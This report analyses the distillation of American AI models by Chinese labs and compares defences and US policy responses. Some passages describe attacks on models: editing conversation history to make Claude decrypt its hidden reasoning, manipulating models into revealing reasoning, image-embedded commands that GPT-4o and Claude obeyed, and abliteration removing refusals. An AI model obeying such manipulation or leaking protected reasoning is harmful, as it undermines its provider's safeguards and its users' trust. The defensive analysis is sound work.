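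Distillation adds to the danger mainly by making open-weight models more capable. UK AISI tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. If distillation explained all of the change, which is unlikely, it would have brought these abilities to open-weight models one to six months sooner, leaving defenders that much less time to fix the flaws that attackers could find with them.

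### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further trained version of K3, in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's hacking ability and then reduced it. That ability had risen steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

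Moonshot measured the effect of removing the security data by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to take control of the program. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, succeeded on 81.0 percent. K3 had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The extra training therefore raised the success rate by 57.5 percentage points with the security data and 48 without it, so removing the data took away only about a sixth of the gain.

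This result supports Anthropic's claim that dangerous abilities develop alongside general ones, since most of the gain in hacking did not need security data. It also shows that a lab can make its models much better at hacking through its own training. In this case, a lab accused of discarding safeguards has added one that abliteration cannot undo. Abliteration can stop a model from refusing to use knowledge it already has, but restoring a missing skill requires training the model again. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable data and computing power can do that.

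AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little scrutiny. This does help defenders, but they have to install each fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed. Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot also cannot monitor their use or update the safeguards, as it could with a model on its own servers.

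### Military papers and patents

The evidence on military use comes largely from two overlapping studies published in July 2026. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more. Cheung published his own account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026). The table lists the main systems the two studies describe.

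| Institution | What it built | Teacher | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Small models that summarise computer code | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summaries about as good as the teacher's, from a model meant to run inside military networks |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police counterterrorism laboratory | A model that reasons step by step | OpenAI's InstructGPT | The researchers report a large improvement |
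| North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry | A text classifier for monitoring social media | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Proposed for use |
| National University of Defense Technology | A smaller image model for drones | No American model named | Described in a 2024 paper |
| Academy of Military Sciences | A target-recognition model | No American model named | Ran on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea |
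| China Electronics Technology Group, state-owned | Models for street cameras that recognise faces in poor light | Apparently Chinese models | Adapted to run on the cameras' own processors |

The papers on drones and target recognition, the projects closest to combat, don't mention an American teacher model. Those projects used distillation in its ordinary sense, to shrink a model to fit on small hardware. The American teachers in the other projects were already old or small when the researchers used them. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. Cheung replies that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so the papers show the minimum that Chinese researchers can do now. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more they can do.

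Some of Cheung's examples also support less than he claims. He presents one paper, from the University of Science and Technology of China, as an attempt to hide a model's origins, but its title and his own note show that it concerns federated learning, in which several parties train a model together, and ways for one of them to sabotage it unnoticed. Another experiment hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two Claude models obeyed them. This is a security problem for those models, but it has nothing to do with distillation. A more relevant survey, by researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposes distilling methods of attacking models' safeguards into small, fast tools, but it doesn't present a working one.

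None of the systems in the table comes with evidence that a unit has adopted it, and academics everywhere publish prototypes that nobody uses. Unit 96941's paper is the most suggestive of actual use, because its researchers had a practical reason to distil. They could not give classified material to an outside company's model, so they trained their own. Reuters reports that they used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, which is hard to reconcile with that reason unless the code was unclassified.

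Contracts are better evidence of military use. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation's record of dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts by Toner's centre at Georgetown, which found systematic routes from commercial labs to the armed forces. These contracts show that the PLA wants Chinese commercial models. But distilling American models helps the PLA only as far as it improved the Chinese models that the PLA buys. Without those Chinese models, the PLA could still download an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

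The PLA, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Anthropic told Reuters that sensitive abilities could end up in distilled models beyond its control. Cheung concludes that the role of distilling Western models in China's AI industry is "not decisive, but it is problematic".

### Customers' requests and private data

Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs relayed requests to Claude matters for security because the requests would have contained customers' data. It alleges that Moonshot answered some of its customers' questions with Claude's replies, so anything those customers had typed or uploaded would have gone through false accounts to an American company.

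DeepSeek's system allegedly searched each request for text showing that it came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, marked those users and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and only afterwards replayed their sessions through Claude.

Anthropic gives examples of what it found in the traffic:

- A Kimi user who probably worked for the PLA uploaded surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.
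- An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working login details belonging to several major companies.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the specifications and goals of its flagship AI programme.
- An IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed working login details for a government database.

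Most of these secrets belonged to Chinese and Russian organisations. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, so the practice may have been a greater security problem for China and Russia than for the United States. Westerners may have been affected too. The sessions that Xiaomi allegedly replayed included the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages, and many of the sessions had come through services that Americans and Europeans use to access different models. Anthropic has no indication that any Americans' data was exposed.

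Anthropic can read the requests it receives, so it is in a good position to know that this material arrived. Its evidence that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent it depends on account records it has not published. Its claim that customers did not know about the relaying is less certain. It calls the relaying silent, but it also says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. The two companies could respond by publishing any notices they gave customers.

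Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to Taiwanese journalist 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026). In July, Moonshot had denied a separate White House claim that it had built K3 by distillation, and credited the model to its own innovations.

Relaying affects only people who use a lab's own service, directly or through another company. A business that runs Kimi's published weights on its own computers is unaffected because it sends nothing to Moonshot.

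## Choosing defences for a model provider

A court cannot take back answers that a lab has already collected, so a provider has to stop unauthorised distillation while the lab still needs access to the provider's model. The provider can act when a customer signs up, when requests arrive and when the model answers. Each defence has drawbacks for honest customers, and distillers try to get around all of them.

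### Checking who the customer is

A provider can ask new customers for identity documents or a company registration, and keep their usage limits low until they have a record of normal use. This makes it harder for one operator to open thousands of accounts under invented names. New accounts are the right place to start because they have the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse, according to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*.

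Customer checks slow down students and small companies and make them hand over private documents. A provider can spare most of these users by asking for documents only when a customer wants a high usage limit. To avoid the checks, distillers would then need many small accounts, which would give investigators more evidence to find.

An evasive customer will probably use somebody else's identity, through a shell company, a reseller or a stolen API key. In a hacking case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that an attacker had used one stolen key for about three weeks.

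OpenAI has started to check resellers too. Since 20 November 2026, its usage policies have required prior approval for any service that connects third parties directly to its models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Apps that use the models only for their own features are exempt. The policies also forbid customers from using the models to write training data or tasks, grade answers or filter data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even on somebody else's behalf. These rules give OpenAI clear grounds for cutting off a reseller, but resellers that already hide their business will not apply for approval.

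Some customers have good reasons to train on a model's answers. The Center for a New American Security notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer tools that let business customers distil custom versions of their models. A provider that offers such tools can be more suspicious of mass collection of answers outside them.

### Finding accounts that belong together

A provider can ban a group of accounts at once when payment details, network addresses or prompts connect them. A harmless-looking prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of versions of it, as AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* explains.

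OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after their first attempt. These numbers don't show how much distillation the bans prevented, because operators can replace the accounts. Alibaba, for example, allegedly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

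Group bans can affect honest customers who share a network or reseller with a distiller. The US agencies also advise providers to look for customers who use far more than their subscription would suggest, and for request volumes typical of a large enterprise, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. A developer who runs many coding agents may show both signs. A provider should therefore require at least two different kinds of link between accounts before banning a group, and should let customers appeal. Distillers are likely to respond by sharing less between accounts and by mixing their requests with those of real customers, as proxy services already do.

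### Classifying requests, and the cost of false alarms

A classifier is a model that sorts requests or answers into permitted and suspicious ones. OpenAI uses one to look for attempts to extract the model's reasoning and another to look for that reasoning in its output, including the commands it sends to outside tools. OpenAI also trains the model on past successful attacks so that it refuses them but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation.

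Distillation is hard to tell apart from legitimate use. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each common extraction method also has harmless uses. For example, a mathematics tutor and a distiller may both ask a model to explain every step.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and, by the company's own measurement, wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI gave no equivalent figure. The effect of a 0.1 percent error rate depends on how much of the traffic is abusive. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 90 percent of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate ones.

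| Abusive share of requests | Abusive requests blocked per day | Honest requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 45,000 | 99,950 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |

The provider wrongly blocks about 100,000 requests a day in every row, but it correctly blocks fewer as abuse declines. If the classifier drives distillers away, a smaller share of its blocks will therefore be correct. For 90 percent of its blocks to be correct when 0.05 percent of requests are abusive, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.005 percent.

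False alarms disrupt coding agents more than people who chat. If false alarms occur at random on 0.1 percent of requests, an agent that sends 50 requests to finish one task has a 4.9 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

A provider can do much better by judging accounts instead of single requests. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests will set off one false alarm on average. If alarms were random, a provider that acted only after ten would wrongly punish about one such account in nine million. In practice they are not random, and a tutoring company whose software always asks for worked steps could reach ten in an afternoon, so a person should review the account before the provider closes it.

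Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. According to 许, it has also charged for blocked requests since 24 September if the safeguard involved has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Charging makes repeated attempts expensive, but customers whom Anthropic blocks by mistake pay for requests that went unanswered.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers that hide reasoning traces and show a summary accept that distillers will get some answers but try to make them less useful for training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much less a student model learns from summaries than from full traces.

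| Company and test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench (attacking known software flaws), most reasoning allowed | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity), most reasoning allowed | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench, little reasoning allowed | 18.0% | 13.6% |

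The traces came from Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test and from a model of the GPT-6 Astra class in OpenAI's. In three of the four comparisons, students trained on full traces scored 8 to 10 points higher than students trained on summaries. In the fourth, OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens instead of about 520,000, and the student trained on summaries did better.

OpenAI's scores in the table were measured after a little reinforcement learning. Before it, the student trained on summaries scored 1.5 percent on SEC-bench Pro, against 13.3 percent for the student trained on full traces. Reinforcement learning then added 29 points to the first student's score, far more than the 12-point gap between the two students. A lab that can run its own reinforcement learning can therefore make up for much of what the provider hides, although it would have gained still more with the traces.

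Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer, including those who would use it to notice that an agent is going wrong. Distillers respond by trying to make the model repeat its reasoning in the visible answer. OpenAI said the operators of a campaign it linked to Moonshot manipulated the model into revealing its reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases.

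### Restricting what customers can edit

In a long conversation, a program sends the earlier messages back with each new request, along with the model's encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic, distillers edited those messages to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning.

Anthropic's API now checks that the standing instructions, tools and messages before each piece of encrypted reasoning are unchanged since the reasoning was produced. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to continue without that reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so an older account is more useful to a distiller. OpenAI made a similar change in GPT-6.2, which discards the affected reasoning automatically. Both companies also prevent older,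 less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning.

Many legitimate programs edit conversations by replacing old messages with a summary to save space, shortening the results of commands, or adding and removing tools. If such a program loses the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Both companies recommend their own tools for shortening conversations. Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's other products don't need to change anything, so the work falls on independent developers, some of whom compete with those products.

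Distillers can leave the conversation unedited and look for another weakness, use an exempt model or switch providers. Still, this defence burdens honest users less than hiding the reasoning did, because a developer can usually solve the problem with a one-time fix.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quoting Anthropic, gives the same reduction as a 10- to 100-fold drop in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Both figures concern reasoning, so they don't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers.

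Anthropic measured this on its own platform and calls the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers switched to a method it has not noticed, it would count them as having stopped.

Exchanges that get past a defence may still be useful to a lab. Zhipu allegedly sent back captured reasoning in 770,609 exchanges. Cutting that number by 90 to 99 percent would leave about 7,700 to 77,000, and the s1 project got a large gain from only 1,000 examples.

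OpenAI measured staged attacks in which six AI models played the attacker, saw only what an outside customer would see, and changed their approach after each response. They extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Differences between the models other than their safeguards may explain part of these drops, and a paid team of researchers may find attacks that the six models missed.

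If each attack takes one exchange that costs 5 cents, a trace costs about 9 cents at the old success rate and 25 dollars at the new one, half of the 50 dollars assumed earlier for a human solution. A distiller who could make a million attempts without a ban would still get 2,000 traces. Real attacks take several exchanges, so they would cost more.

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies because they measure different things. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that there is also no good way to compare results in academic work on such defences, because researchers have no shared account of what a distiller can do.

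### Altering answers to suspected distillers

According to Executive Gov, the US agencies advise providers to make targeted changes to their responses, such as "subtly altering outputs" for suspected distillers, so that the outputs are less useful for training. A disclosed change would not be subtle, so in practice the advice means giving some customers worse answers without telling them.

The best reason to alter answers instead of blocking requests is that a visible block shows a distiller which request failed, and the distiller can then rephrase it until it works. An altered answer gives no such hint. It may also get into the training data and make the student model worse, and the distiller's lab then has to use staff time and computing power to find out why.

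The objection is that many of the suspects would be innocent. If 0.05 percent of requests were abusive, 69 percent of the altered answers in the example above would go to honest customers, almost 100,000 a day. Customers who see a block can complain, rephrase the request or use another model, but if they get subtly worse code instead, they may put it into a product. They won't complain about an alteration they haven't noticed, so the provider also loses its main way of learning about its mistakes.

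Planting errors in a model's answers would probably hurt honest customers more than distillers. Labs discard code that fails its tests, and the agencies themselves say that the Chinese labs have built systems to detect tampering. An ordinary customer may have neither tests nor such systems.

Researchers have looked for ways to change a model's output so that the answer stays correct but a student model learns less from it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before anyone saw it. A simple instruction made the text much less useful for training, and the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewriting could also add a watermark, which the researchers detected in student models with essentially no false alarms.

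According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), earlier methods left visible oddities that a distiller could spot and filter out. The paper's own method changes the few sentences that most affect where the reasoning goes. The altered text remained coherent, but student models trained on it did worse. However, Javaheri and colleagues found that such defences break easily once the student goes through reinforcement learning, which any serious lab would do anyway. Rewriting also means that customers who read the reasoning to check an answer see steps the model did not take.

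Anthropic has already announced one kind of hidden intervention, but not to stop distillation. Willison (2026) quotes its June statement that its blocks on distillation attempts are visible, but that its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models "will not be visible to the user". These safeguards make the model less helpful, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day for the provider in the example. Willison, a software developer, believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

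The agencies' advice is too broad. A provider would do better to block individual requests openly and to alter answers only for groups of accounts that its investigators have tied to a distillation campaign. The alterations should not make answers less correct, and the provider should disclose the practice in its terms, which would warn customers without telling a distiller which accounts are under suspicion.

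### Transcripts that distillers buy

All these defences work best when the distiller sends the requests. A lab that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, has no account for the provider to check or ban. The requests come from people using the model for their own work, so there is nothing for a classifier to flag and the provider has no reason to alter the answers.

A reseller with 2,000 customers who each submit ten coding tasks a day would have 600,000 tasks after a month. Each would include the model's edits, commands and final answer, along with any reasoning summary the provider displays.

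Hiding the reasoning still limits what the buyer gets. Anthropic has gone further with four recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, whose encrypted reasoning now works only in the account that produced it or in linked accounts. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects private information if a transcript leaks. But honest customers who switch between unlinked accounts lose the earlier reasoning, which makes the next answer slower and more expensive.

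Watermarks would survive a resale, but they could only help to prove the copying afterwards. Finding and cutting off the reseller is more direct. OpenAI's approval rule may help with resellers that want to operate openly. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there who want the model have to use unofficial channels, and Anthropic's ban therefore supports the market that supplies the transcripts.

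A distiller can also switch to a provider with weaker defences, as Moonshot reportedly did by turning to Google's and Meta's models. Anthropic therefore wants other providers to adopt similar measures, but these measures mean refusing paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At the prices assumed earlier, each trillion would have brought in between 5 million dollars, if it were all input, and 25 million, if it were all output. For the example company, which earns 150 million dollars for each month it leads, refusing several trillion tokens would be worth the lost revenue if it lengthened the lead by a month, but not if the distillers got equally good answers from a competitor.

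## Choosing government measures

Providers can close accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they cannot punish a lab in China or make a competitor tighten its defences. By early December 2026 the US government had put two relevant measures into effect, a White House memorandum on distillation and a rule on overseas computing. Members of Congress and outside experts had proposed several more.

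These measures are hard to compare because they target different acts. A ban on false accounts, a limit on chips and a limit on using Chinese models would each require different proof and burden different bystanders. They also differ in whether they can still work after a lab has published its weights, since anyone may then have a copy.

### Leaving it to contracts

The government could leave distillation to private lawsuits and existing criminal law. The ordinary standards of proof would apply, and any damages or penalties would fall only on the defendant. This approach suits a dispute with an American start-up but does little about a lab with no assets outside China or weights that people have already downloaded.

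According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the White House considers existing computer fraud and trade secret laws inadequate against extraction on this scale. But a stricter statute would have the same weakness, because US authorities could not enforce it in China.

Some evidence also favors restraint. The providers' own safeguards, not a government penalty, reportedly helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If those safeguards keep working, penalties will add less than their supporters expect.

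### Sharing intelligence and writing guidance

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. AP (2026) reported it as a vow to crack down on foreign companies, but it contains no penalties. Just Security lists what Kratsios committed the administration to do:

- tell American AI companies what it learns about industrial-scale distillation, including who is behind it
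- help those companies coordinate with one another
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping such campaigns
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

NSTM-4 directs agencies and puts no duty on companies. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the kind of intelligence sharing that Kratsios promised. Such sharing can help providers a great deal, since each one sees only its own traffic. The evidence behind a tip can also be weaker than a penalty would need, because a provider can check the tip against its own records before it closes an account. The advisory's muddled lists of models show why providers should make that check.

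The think tank IAPS, in *AI Distillation Attacks*, wants the White House to add specific ways of holding distillers to account and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Just Security's main request is smaller, asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that AI companies may share narrow security information, such as the signatures of false-account networks. It expects that such sharing is already lawful but that company lawyers will be slow to approve it without guidance.

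In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, presented the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would also convene companies and officials to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

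Harrigan argues that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind. In this account, Chinese labs copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, wait for the American market to falter, and then spend heavily to overtake. The claim about cost is partly right, since a model's answers cost little compared with a large training run, but a distiller still needs chips and staff. Chinese labs also do not appear to be holding back by choice. Moonshot, for example, has been looking for more computing power in Europe.

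Whitesides argues more modestly that each month of delay gives the United States another month to build safeguards. Guidance would probably cause less delay than that suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI already know more about these campaigns than NIST does. It would help smaller providers most, and distillers would turn to them next.

The most valuable part of the bill may be its requirement that NIST define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of open models. Prosecutors, courts and providers could then all use the same definition. A drawback of public guidance is that the labs can read it too.

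### Checking identities at resellers and cloud companies

Proxy services succeed because nobody in the chain has to know who the final customer is. The government could require American companies that resell access to models, including large cloud companies, to verify their customers and keep records.

Officials have done something similar for chips. A Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires companies that want licences for certain advanced chips to show that the recipient screens its remote users, and to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the proposal covered rented computers, not answers bought through an API. No federal rule appears to require identity checks from companies that resell a model's answers.

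Such a rule would target false accounts directly, without requiring anyone to prove distillation. Its weakness is that identities are cheap. Suppose a proxy operator can rent a real person's documents for 20 dollars. Documents for the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's alleged first pool would then cost about 100,000 dollars, or 1.3 percent of the 7.6 million dollars that 151 million exchanges might have cost. If each verified customer could send only 100 requests a day, the operator would need about 16,400 identities to keep up Alibaba's average rate. Those would cost 328,000 dollars, still only about 4 percent of the 7.6 million.

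Identity checks would therefore be more useful for producing evidence than for raising costs. Investigators could find the people who lent their documents and ask who paid them. As with providers' own checks, the rule would burden fewer honest customers if it covered only those who want high usage limits. It could not bind the sellers on Taobao, who are outside American jurisdiction, but it could bind the American reseller or cloud company that supplies them.

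### H.R. 8283, blacklists and sanctions

The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 22 April to send it to the full House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Reports that lawmakers have "passed" the bill refer to this committee vote. *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), from the tracker The Lobby, gives the result as 43 to 0 and lists no vote by the full House or the Senate. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Its backers hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January, either that way or separately, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

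Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, the executive branch would determine which foreign entities had extracted the capabilities of American models and which had supplied networks of false accounts for doing so. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report yearly for three years, and publish a list of the attackers. A committee of several departments would then vote on whether to add them, and some companies they control, to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property and ban Americans from dealing with them.

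If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first report would be due in late July 2027. If Moonshot kept to its usual pace of one major model every six months, it would have released another by then.

#### What the penalties would do

The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export law. To list a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company acts against American security or foreign policy. This is a lower standard than a civil court applies, and the decisions are largely exempt from judicial review.

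A listing would also change less than it seems to. In May 2026 the department said that advanced chips already need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). A listing would mainly add limits on ordinary software and older equipment. It would not stop a lab from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them.

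Zhipu (Z.AI) has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation. Anthropic accuses it of carrying out large-scale distillation in the summer of 2026, and the company has kept releasing strong open-weight models. Zhipu was already listed and had nothing to gain by stopping, so its record does not settle whether the threat of a listing would deter other companies, such as Alibaba, which has much more business to lose.

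*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no lab had been added to the list over distillation by mid-October. The House chairmen were still calling for penalties on 20 November.

Freezing a company's property is much harsher, because American banks, hosting companies and customers would have to stop dealing with it. The bill would permit a freeze without requiring one, and according to Just Security, that discretion creates leverage. A president could hold off as long as the labs closed their false accounts and made commitments that outsiders could verify. The Entity List offers less room for such a bargain, since departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it. Under the bill, a president could also trade the sanctions away for something unrelated to AI.

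Such sanctions could affect American companies that build products on Chinese weights. A company that paid Moonshot for a licence would have to stop, but one that downloaded free weights might be unaffected, because the emergency powers law that the bill relies on exempts "information or informational materials". No court has decided whether a model's weights qualify.

CBO expects the bill to affect very few people and entities, and to cost private companies well below $214 million a year. But it made that estimate on 28 May, before Anthropic accused Alibaba and the agencies named six companies. Blocking sanctions on Alibaba alone could cost more than that, because it has a New York share listing and an American cloud business.

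#### The dispute over definition and proof

Critics mainly object that the bill makes a breach of private terms the test for sanctions. As 何 reports, they point out that terms of service differ between companies and change often. OpenAI lets a customer train an in-house model to sort documents, but Anthropic's clause has no such exception, so the same act could lead to a federal penalty with one provider and not the other. A provider could also widen the reach of American sanctions by editing its terms. The critics want Congress to make sanctions depend on both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

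Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly trained a model on about 5,000 of o1's answers. They may well have broken OpenAI's terms, but nobody has accused them of using false accounts. They could end up on the same public list as Alibaba under a test based on terms, but not under the critics' test. The committee amended the bill before approving it, and CBO describes the amended version as aimed at foreign entities that "illicitly access" a model's technical characteristics to build another model. How far the bill reaches therefore depends on what counts as illicit.

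The critics also fear that the public list would rely on AI companies' own disclosures, without independent checks. This concern is well founded, since most of the published figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused labs. The critics propose that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and that the bill protect open-source development and safety research.

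Supporters see a national security threat that existing law does not deter. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action argues that the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls. A lab that trains on an American model's answers needs less computing power of its own, so distillation weakens those controls. Hansen, a student writer, argues that the bill would give the United States more time to develop its models safely.

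Just Security's reply on proof is more persuasive. It concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab, and says that the required assessment would establish this. The debate has so far depended mostly on what the affected companies chose to disclose. The assessment would be worth having even without sanctions, provided the government published enough for outsiders to check it.

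CBO expects the bill's information sharing and reporting to require the equivalent of five full-time staff and about $7 million a year. That is a small team for tracing networks that allegedly sent Claude more than a million requests a day.

Penalties also miss some of the copying. Just Security cites an analysis by a Taiwanese institute that found other Chinese labs pick up extracted abilities from published weights and techniques. A lab that learned from Kimi might never have sent a request to Claude, in which case it would not appear on a list of labs that did.

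### The rule on overseas computing

The Commerce Department's rule on overseas computing is the strictest measure now in force, and it does not mention copying. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips.

BIS had long treated remote use of a computer as outside its powers. As recently as June, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reached that conclusion from three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014. It also noted that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau that power. The November rule avoids this limit by regulating the chips. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

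"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip hours on a closely related chip, which would take about five months on 760 chips. A lab could still train a model of V3's size below the limit, but not one like Kimi K3.

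Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. So a lab might rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for pre-training, in which the chips constantly exchange results, but would work better for reinforcement learning, because many separate sites can each run the model to generate its attempts.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and may still change the rule.

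The rule requires no evidence of distillation, which makes it easy to apply but unfair as a punishment for copying. It affects Chinese companies that have never used a false account, and the data centres that rent to them. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. As a result, a Thai company with no Chinese customers may now have to wait for its chips.

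John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead. The rule is likely to slow Chinese labs more than any penalty for distillation would. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects its releases to slow sharply if it loses all its overseas computing.

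The rule could increase or reduce distillation. A lab with fewer chips has more reason to collect answers generated on someone else's computers, but it also has fewer chips for the reinforcement learning that must follow, so each answer is less useful to it. The rule can delay the next model, but it does not affect weights that are already public, because anyone outside China can run them on their own chips.

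### Limits on using Chinese models

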